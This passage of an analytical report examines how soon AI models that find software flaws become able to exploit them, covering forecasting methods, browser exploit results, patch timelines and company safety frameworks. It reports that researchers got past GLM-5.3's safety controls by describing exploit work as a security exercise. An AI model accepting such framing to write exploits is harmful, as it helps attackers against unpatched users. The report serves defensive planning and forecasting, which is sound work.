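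The curve can be fitted only if some models score above the floor. In the standard ExploitBench tests, every public model scored zero for full control, so a forecaster could not have predicted where scores would start to rise. Partial scores would help, but they would forecast partial progress rather than full control. Ruan and colleagues also fitted average performance, whereas a warning concerns the first model to succeed. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) addresses this second problem by estimating the best performance models can attain.

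To turn such a curve into a date, one also has to forecast general capability. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, did this in two steps. They drew a straight line from release date to Elo, a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer, and then fitted an S-curve from Elo to the benchmark score:

Elo = c × date + d, and score = σ(e × Elo + f).

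They tested six versions of the method by fitting older models and predicting newer ones.

| Method | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Date, then a summary of benchmark scores | 8.2 |
| Date, then Elo | 9.5 |
| Compute, then a summary of benchmark scores | 10.5 |
| Compute directly | 11.9 |
| Date directly | 12.5 |
| Compute, then Elo | 19.7 |

These errors are large compared with the lag. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that the best score on the security benchmark Cybench would rise from 66% in January 2026 to 90% around December, or about two points a month. At that pace, an error of 9.5 points corresponds to roughly four months. A forecaster estimating the lag this way would have to predict two dates, each with an error about as long as the whole Firefox lag. Errors in forecasting general capability would affect both dates and partly cancel out, but errors specific to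 finding or exploiting vulnerabilities would not cancel out.

Elicitation can shift the dates even more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Verified with the team's simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one. The forecast date for reaching 90% was January 2028 with results from the simple scaffold alone, and March 2026 with the best public results added.

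Missing data limits all these methods. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined 62 AI systems and found no published training compute for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed 2026 release in the sample. None of the 35 open-weight systems had a METR time horizon. The methods also rely on trends that may not exist. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that in most cases, performance on a specific task did not follow a predictable law, even with the same training and test data.

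### Fine-tuning an earlier model

A developer can also look for an ability that is about to appear by training a weaker model on it. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that fine-tuned models begin to do better than chance earlier than models that only see a few examples in the prompt. The more examples they train on, the earlier this happens.

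The method uses a model's loss, L, which measures how badly it predicts text and falls as training continues. The team modelled performance as flat until the loss falls to a certain level, E, and rising in a straight line after that:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B.

They fine-tuned several stages of a small model on different numbers of examples, D, and fitted a curve for how E changes:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C.

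Reducing D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which a model should gain the ability without fine-tuning.

On four language benchmarks, forecasts from a 3-billion-parameter model came within 0.1 units of the loss at which the ability appeared. The team then removed the later training stages to see how early a forecast would still work. On one benchmark, it worked with up to 4.3 times less compute than the first successful model used, but only 1.9 times less on another. Pimpale and colleagues cite 2022 research in which the compute for large training runs doubled about every nine months. At that rate, the forecasts would give between eight and 19 months' notice. Developers also learn to do more with the same compute, so the notice would probably be shorter.

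That would be longer than the Firefox lag, but nobody knows whether the method works for exploits. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may help less when an agent has to combine many skills. They tried the method on a difficult programming benchmark and forecast that Llama 2 models would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion, so they could not check the forecast. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and using it on exploits would mean training a model to write them.

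### Two successes in 300 attempts

In February 2026, Opus 4.6 exploited Firefox flaws in two of several hundred attempts. If there were exactly 300 attempts, the estimated success rate would be 0.67%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08% to 2.4%. The table shows the probability of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts, using the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| | Low end of interval | Estimate | High end of interval |
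|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate per attempt | 0.08% | 0.67% | 2.4% |
| At least one success in 1,000 attempts | 55% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |

At the $4,000 that Anthropic spent on its attempts, 300 would have cost about $13 each, so 1,000 would cost about $13,000.

The real chance is lower if the successes come from a few easy flaws. A model that could exploit only one flaw in 20 would have at most a 5% chance of exploiting a randomly chosen flaw, even with 1,000 attempts.

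In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) estimate how success rates vary between problems. They fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, to the number of successes on each problem. They then average 1 − (1 − p)^k over that distribution, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, to predict the share of problems a model would solve in k attempts. They also run more of their test attempts on the hardest problems, because those determine how much a large number of attempts will help. Their predictions were more accurate than those of earlier methods when checked against 10,000 real attempts per problem. But the method assumes that each attempt starts afresh, so it doesn't cover an agent that learns from its failures.

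A similar method deals with behaviour that testers may never see at all. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability p that each of up to 1,000 prompts would produce a harmful answer. They converted each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and fitted a straight line to the ten highest:

log(1/n) = aψ + b.

Extending the line predicts the score of the most dangerous prompt among n prompts. Forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts were within a factor of ten of the true highest probability 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Jones and colleagues assumed that later prompts would be of the same kind as the tested ones, but a determined attacker's prompts would not be.

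Both methods forecast what the same model will do with more attempts. Forecasting the next model also requires an assumption about progress, but a rare success still helps because it shows that the model can complete every step. In the chain-of-steps model, a 0.67% success rate on a 20-step job means that each step succeeds about 78% of the time. If the failure rate per step halves every six months, the success rate for the whole job passes 50% after about 16 months. This calculation cannot be done for a model that finds 90% of flaws but has never exploited one, because a single step it cannot complete could keep its success rate at zero indefinitely.

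ExploitBench offers some evidence that rare successes at taking control may predict frequent ones. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro triggered similar numbers of flaws, but of the three only GPT-5.5 ever took full control, and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, probably did so through many of the flaws. Similarly, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice on Firefox just before another model succeeded 181 times. These are only two cases, chosen with hindsight, and rare successes give less warning than the ability to find flaws because they come later.

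### How published forecasts turned out

| Forecast | Made in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A model will score 90% on Cybench around December 2026 (95% interval: April 2026 to April 2029) | February 2025 | Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges Anthropic used by April 2026 |
| The gap between finding and exploiting flaws is unlikely to last very long | March 2026 | Mythos Preview largely closed it on Firefox by April |
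| Another company will need 6 to 18 months to match Mythos Preview | April 2026 | GPT-5.5 came close on a network attack within weeks |
| Models as capable as Mythos Preview will be widely available in 6 to 12 months | May 2026 | GLM-5.3 came close in August |

Anthropic's March forecast gave no date for the gap to close, so nobody can score its timing. It would have been just as right if the gap had lasted until the summer.

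All three dated forecasts were too slow or on track to be. The Cybench result came about eight months before the forecast's central date, at the very start of its interval. Anthropic used only 35 of the benchmark's challenges, so the comparison is approximate. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it left out the gains from letting models reason for longer.

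Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* reports Anthropic's estimate that a rival would take six to 18 months to catch up. It also reports AISI's finding that GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step network attack in two of ten attempts, against three of ten for Mythos Preview. With so few attempts, GPT-5.5's true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 56%. GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on a range of shorter hacking exercises. Catching up on browser exploitation took longer, since GPT-5.5 was far behind on ExploitBench. Sol probably did so by July, about three months after the estimate, or half of Anthropic's minimum.

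In May, Cheng and colleagues forecast wide availability between late November 2026 and May 2027. In August, according to Axios, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, the test of reproducing known flaws, slightly above Mythos Preview's 83%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol among the models Z.ai tested. It exploited 130 flaws in a public ExploitGym test with six hours per task, while Mythos Preview had exploited 157 with two hours per task on a slightly larger set. GLM-5.3 was therefore level with Mythos Preview at finding flaws and somewhat behind at exploiting them. Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. On that schedule, anyone could download the model less than four months after the forecast.

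The three errors probably have a common cause, the faster progress of 2026. If a forecaster shortened every estimate to correct for them and progress then slowed, the new estimates would be too early.

### Using the order without a date

The lag between finding a flaw and being able to exploit it is most useful for forecasting in hardened software. In the Firefox, Windows and browser-engine tests, many models could trigger flaws before any could reliably exploit them, and Anthropic's warning based on that order came true within weeks. The design of these tests partly guarantees that order, but one model could still have gained both abilities at once.

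However, the evidence comes mainly from two developers within a few months of each other, and much of it comes from Mythos Preview. The measured order of the two abilities disappears or reverses in smart contracts and persuasion. Where the order holds, how long the lag lasts has not been established. A defender who planned for a three-month lag starting from the March announcement would have been late on Firefox.

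A forecaster could instead give the probability that the next model generation will be able to act. On browser flaws, Anthropic and OpenAI each took about one generation to go from rare successes to many. But with only two cases, the true probability could be as low as 22% at 95% confidence. On Windows, Opus 4.7 triggered 13 flaws, yet Opus 4.8 exploited nothing. A high finding rate is therefore a reason to start testing heavily for rare exploits on that kind of software. The first confirmed exploit is a reason to expect many more, possibly from the next model.

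## Would the warning leave enough time to respond?

A warning is useful only if the lag between a model being able to find a problem and being able to act on it is longer than the time it takes to notice the first ability, announce it and respond. Much of the browser evidence fits a lag of two to four months. That is usually long enough to install a fix that already exists, but too short to find a new flaw, fix it and get the fix onto most machines.

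### How long a response takes

Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw reports it privately and gives the software's maker a fixed period to release a fix before the details become public. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which gives makers 120 days. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. This counts only flaws that the makers fixed, so the typical wait across all reported flaws is probably longer.

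Users then have to receive the fix. For the 18 Firefox flaws that Xiao and colleagues studied, Mozilla released the fix to users a median of 19 days after publishing it in its open code. Their fast example for Windows was Microsoft's Autopatch service, where an update typically takes seven days to reach 90% of enrolled devices and a forced restart follows on day 11. Most organisations are slower. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), a summary of a large annual study of data breaches, gives a median time to patch of 43 days, up from 32.

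Suppose it takes a month to notice and announce that a model can find a certain kind of flaw. If the model becomes able to act on such flaws two months after it can first find them, the warning leaves about 30 days to respond. A four-month lag leaves about 90.

| Response | Time needed | Two-month lag | Four-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows update reaches 90% of managed devices | 7 days | In time | In time |
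| Mozilla releases a Firefox fix it has published | 19 days | In time | In time |
| Typical organisation installs a patch | 43 days | Too late | In time |
| Maker fixes a privately reported flaw | 96–119 days | Too late | Too late |
| Search, fix and installation | 153–176 days | Too late | Too late |

The last row adds the two weeks that Claude Opus 4.6 spent searching Firefox to the median times for fixing a flaw and installing the patch. The sum of medians may not equal the median total, so five to six months is a rough figure. Even if the ability were noticed and announced immediately, a four-month lag would barely cover fixing the flaw.

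Some software makers respond much faster. Lbath and colleagues found that in 2026 Google's Chrome team fixed flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 36 to 45 days, and flaws whose reports named an AI system as the finder in a median of 16 to 26 days. According to Carlini and colleagues, Mozilla fixed all the flaws that Opus 4.6 found in Firefox's JavaScript engine in Firefox 148, which came out on 24 February 2026. That was ten days before Anthropic described the gap between finding and exploiting. Mozilla didn't have to wait for this public warning because Anthropic had reported the flaws to it privately.

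Many reports at once are harder to handle than a single one. By November 2026, maintainers had fixed only 165 (5%) of the 3,216 flaws that Anthropic had reported to them directly. They had fixed 25% of another 1,871 that an outside firm had reviewed first. The fix rate for Google's Big Sleep, which sends far fewer reports, was 94%. Lbath and colleagues warn that these programmes cover different software and reports of different ages, and that bulk reports had a low fix rate even before language models. Even so, a team that can fix ten flaws a month needs ten months to fix a hundred, however quickly it could fix any one of them.

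### What was happening inside Anthropic

The public warning about Opus 4.6 came after Anthropic's staff had begun using Mythos Preview, so the company and the public had different amounts of time to respond.

| Date (2026) | Event | Days from the public warning |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Staff start using an early Mythos Preview | −10 |
| 6 March | Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 finds flaws far better than it exploits them | 0 |
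| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 32 |
| About 28 August | Z.ai's planned release date for GLM-5.3's weights | 175 |

Early signs of the model's general abilities concerned Anthropic enough that it held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use the model widely, which it had not done with earlier models. The system card doesn't date the model's first working browser exploit. But testing took up about the last month before the April announcement, so the gap had probably closed inside the company, or was about to, while Anthropic was still reporting it publicly. The statement was accurate for Opus 4.6, the model it described, and these dates don't show whether the people who wrote it knew what the next model could do.

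People outside Anthropic had at most 32 days of useful warning, though some defenders heard earlier. *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's launch partners had access to the model weeks before the announcement, and argues that this raised the question of whether the company should have published its risk analysis sooner.

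Governments may also get advance access. A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. If the framework had applied to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had allowed the full 30 days before its announcement, government access would have started on 8 March, twelve days after staff began using the model. Thirty days is enough to distribute an existing Windows or Firefox fix, but it is about a third of the time a software maker typically takes to produce a fix.

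### When the fix gives away the flaw

Defenders also have to respond to each new flaw, and they now have very little time to do so. Publishing a fix reveals the flaw to attackers, who can exploit it on users' machines until the fix arrives there. This interval, called the patch gap, used to be fairly safe because writing an exploit was slow. Xiao and colleagues note that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's fix, and that in a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

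Mythos Preview could already do this work in hours, but few people had access to it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) repeated the exercise for Epoch AI with GLM-5.3, which anyone can download. They gave the model only the information that was public when each Firefox version came out, including fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. GLM-5.3 compromised all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. In each case, visiting a web page was enough to let the attacker read a file from the user's computer.

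Computing cost about $1,000 per version, and the fastest attempt took 12 of the 48 hours allowed. In total, though, Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including building a realistic test environment, and a similar sum on Chrome, where every attack failed. A published fix was not always enough to produce an attack, because attacks on the most recent versions needed a second flaw that nobody had made public. Mozilla patched that flaw in Firefox 159 after the team reported it, which should make such attacks harder.

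If G is the time between publishing a fix and shipping it, and X is the time needed to write an exploit, users are exposed for at least G − X. With the median G of 19 days and an exploit that takes two days to write, that is 17 days. Mozilla and Google now update their browsers weekly, which cuts the exposure to no more than about five days for a fix that makes the next release. Keeping the fix out of public code until it is ready to ship would remove that exposure, though this is awkward for projects that do all their work in public.

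A flaw may not stay secret for long. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, describes fixing a flaw in a web library he helps maintain. Minutes after he made the proposed fix public, his server logged attempts to exploit the same kind of flaw. Automated scanners try common attacks all the time, so the timing could be a coincidence. But he also found that his own AI agents could locate the exploit from only a rough description of the problem.

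Coordinated disclosure is based on the assumption that nobody else will find a flaw while the software's maker is working on it. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. In October 2026, by contrast, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a language used to build websites, within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed secrecy period ended.

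### Early warnings in company safety frameworks

The developer of a model is the first to see what it can do, so it can start responding before the public hears anything. Google DeepMind has the most explicit warning system of the three leading US companies. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets critical capability levels, at which a model could pose severe risks unless the company adds safeguards. The company checks for these levels with "early warning evaluations", each with an alert threshold that a model should reach some time before the critical level. This gap is meant to prevent a model from reaching the critical level unnoticed between rounds of tests.

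How early the alert must go off depends on how often the tests run. In the worst case, a model passes the alert threshold just after a test. If I is the interval between tests, the margin M between the alert and the dangerous ability has to satisfy

M > I + R.

If tests run every three months and safeguards take two months to prepare, the lag between a model finding flaws and being able to exploit them must be more than five months. A lag of two to four months is too short, but it could be enough with monthly tests and safeguards that are nearly ready in advance.

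Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies safeguards before models reach the critical levels. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some domains. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls these an improvement but objects that the framework still depends on the company's own judgement, with limited outside accountability.

Anthropic has moved away from fixed triggers. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the first version of its policy, the company committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, puts more weight on regular Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from the company's models, though Anthropic must still say whether a model has crossed certain thresholds. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling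 Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, keeps the Risk Reports and has provisions for outside reviewers.

When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview under this policy, it considered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but not cyberattacks as a separate category. The company restricted the model because of its cybersecurity capabilities, but said this decision did not stem from the policy's requirements. Anthropic's largest response to a model's ability to exploit flaws therefore came from a judgement made at the time, and another company, or Anthropic under more commercial pressure, might have judged differently.

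Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, uses automated tests with "indicative thresholds", and experts study models with high scores more closely. A model reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model that only finds flaws would not meet that definition.

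None of these cyber thresholds triggers preparation for exploitation just because a model can find flaws. One of Google DeepMind's alert thresholds could do so if the company based it on the share of flaws a model can find.

Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, propose something closer to such a trigger. They divide a dangerous ability into "precursory capabilities" and place each in a zone according to how near it is to a red line. Developers would tell government AI safety institutes about a precursory capability as soon as internal tests revealed it, before releasing the model. Institutes would protect the information more strictly as a model moved into zones nearer the red line, and would share it with their counterparts abroad.

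This would mainly reduce D, the delay before defenders hear the warning. It would not lengthen the lag between a model finding problems and being able to act on them, and somebody would still have to decide which zone the ability to find problems belongs in. Based on the Firefox evidence, it belongs very near the red line. The Windows tests would suggest a zone further back, because two successive public models triggered most of the flaws but exploited none.

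### The wait for open-weight models

Most criminals never had access to Mythos Preview. What matters for defence against them is often when a model with similar skills becomes free to download, because its developer can then no longer monitor users, block requests or withdraw it. If W is the open-weight delay, the rule becomes

L + W − D > R.

In July 2026, AISI estimated W at four to seven months for cyber skills, down from a range of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. If the lag is two to four months and noticing and announcing take one month, defenders would have five to ten months. Searching for flaws, fixing them and installing the patches would take five to six months, so defenders could finish in time except at the bottom of that range.

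The events of 2026 fell near that bottom end. The planned release of GLM-5.3's weights was 175 days after the March warning and 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A maintainer who started work on 6 March and took the typical time at every stage would have finished at about the time of the release.

Other estimates of the delay are mostly longer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Lbath and colleagues found a delay of about eight months across twelve security benchmarks, with a range of 5.4 to 10.0 months. For general ability, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured a delay of only 93 days for the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December.

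The delay may also be longer for exploiting flaws than for finding them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat the previous best open-weight model on offensive security tasks but fully exploited none of the ExploitBench flaws. If that pattern holds, a defender who uses an average of all cyber skills will underestimate the time left before exploitation spreads. AISI's estimate could be too short or too long, because it doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat jumps as large as those of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

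A developer can lengthen W by holding back a model's weights. Axios reports that Z.ai held GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls. Two weeks is long enough for a Windows update to reach most managed devices, but five days shorter than the median wait for a Firefox fix. The controls did little to stop misuse, at least in the Epoch AI experiment. Ament and colleagues described their work to the model as a security exercise, and neither the model nor the companies hosting it refused.

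### False alarms and misses

Whether to act on a warning also depends on the cost of being wrong. Suppose the dangerous ability follows with probability p, and defenders who start now have a probability q of finishing in time. If preparation costs C and would prevent harm worth H, it is worth starting when

p × q × H > C.

The two browser cases are compatible with a p as low as 22% for the next model generation. If defenders also have only a 50% chance of finishing in time, preparation is worthwhile when the harm it would prevent is more than about nine times its cost.

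A defender who speeds up software updates or adopts programming languages that prevent memory errors loses little if the warning is a false alarm, because both measures also help against human attackers. Lbath and colleagues cite research in which silent automatic updates fixed half of 8.4 million vulnerable computers in 27 days, compared with 41 days when people had to install the updates themselves. Programming languages that prevent memory errors have an even larger effect, though it takes years. Memory errors fell from 76% of the flaws in Google's Android platform in 2019 to below 20% in 2025.

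Holding back a model or rushing thousands of reports to volunteer maintainers calls for stronger evidence, such as a confirmed exploit, even though waiting for it uses up most of the lag between finding flaws and being able to exploit them. A needless delay costs the developer revenue and denies defenders a useful tool, while a flood of reports takes maintainers' time away from the flaws that matter most.

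A miss can do far more harm than a false alarm, but the harm depends on who gets the ability first. When Anthropic's model became able to exploit Firefox within weeks of the warning, the company could still restrict access. If the first such model had been open-weight, the same forecasting error would have left defenders no more time to respond.

### Ability and actual attacks

So far, the harm has grown much more slowly than the models' abilities. VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks, examined 1,061 flaws attributed to AI-assisted discovery. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports evidence of real attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3%. That is close to the 1.4% overall ratio of newly attacked flaws to newly published flaws.

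The 1.3% figure eases the worry that AI-assisted research would give attackers a supply of unusually useful flaws, but it is less relevant to the lag. The 1,061 flaws were all disclosed, so they exclude any that attackers found with AI and kept secret. The figure also doesn't show how often attackers used AI to write exploits for flaws that people had found.

VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. This seems to conflict with the results of Lbath and colleagues, who used a list kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and found a median of two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026, with no trend.

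The main difference is which flaws they count. VulnCheck includes every flaw with its first known attack in the period, even if the flaw had been public for years. Lbath and colleagues include only flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of publication. An invented example shows how this can produce both results. Suppose attackers first use seven flaws in one year, at the following ages in days:

2, 4, 80, 120, 300, 500, 900.

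The median is 120. The next year, the two oldest are missing:

2, 4, 80, 120, 300.

The median is now 80 days, although no flaw was attacked any sooner. Among flaws attacked within 90 days, the median is 4 days in both years.

In the real data, the total number of attacked flaws rose, so the median can't have fallen simply because old ones dropped out. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 2026*, counted about 200 flaws attacked within 31 days of publication, in line with half-years in 2024 (196) and 2025 (194). Garrity also found that the share attacked on or before the day of publication was 23.4%, down from 29.0% in 2025 and close to the 23.6% in 2024. The drop in the median therefore seems to come from flaws that attackers first used more than a month after publication. One possible reason is that 45% more flaws became public than in the previous six months, which lowers the average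 age of all public flaws.

A median of two to five days also cannot fall much further. Lbath and colleagues cite Mandiant figures showing that the average time from a patch to the first observed attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023, before language models were finding flaws in real software. Attackers had already become fast at exploiting the few flaws they cared about. Any effect of AI may appear first in the number of flaws they exploit, which had grown by only 10% in six months while the number of published flaws grew by 45%.

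Lbath and colleagues suggest two explanations for the steady timing. Defenders may have handled a larger number of serious flaws without slowing down, or attackers may not yet be using these models at scale or in ways that show up in the lists. The public records are not enough to tell these explanations apart, because few of them name the tool used to find a flaw or carry out an attack. Under the second explanation, defenders have had extra time only because attackers have been slow to adopt the models, and nobody has a method for forecasting when attackers will catch up.

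The figures also stop too early to settle this. VulnCheck's cover attacks up to June 2026, and those from Lbath and colleagues cover flaws published up to mid-July, but GLM-5.3 became free to download only in August. In late October, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described a run of critical disclosures, nicknamed "Black October", as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. These were disclosures rather than attacks, and Lambert cautions that a large suspected theft from a cryptocurrency exchange that month is a poor indicator because the industry has a long history of hacks. The attack records for autumn 2026 will be the first to cover a period in which anyone could run a model that turns a browser fix into an exploit within two days.
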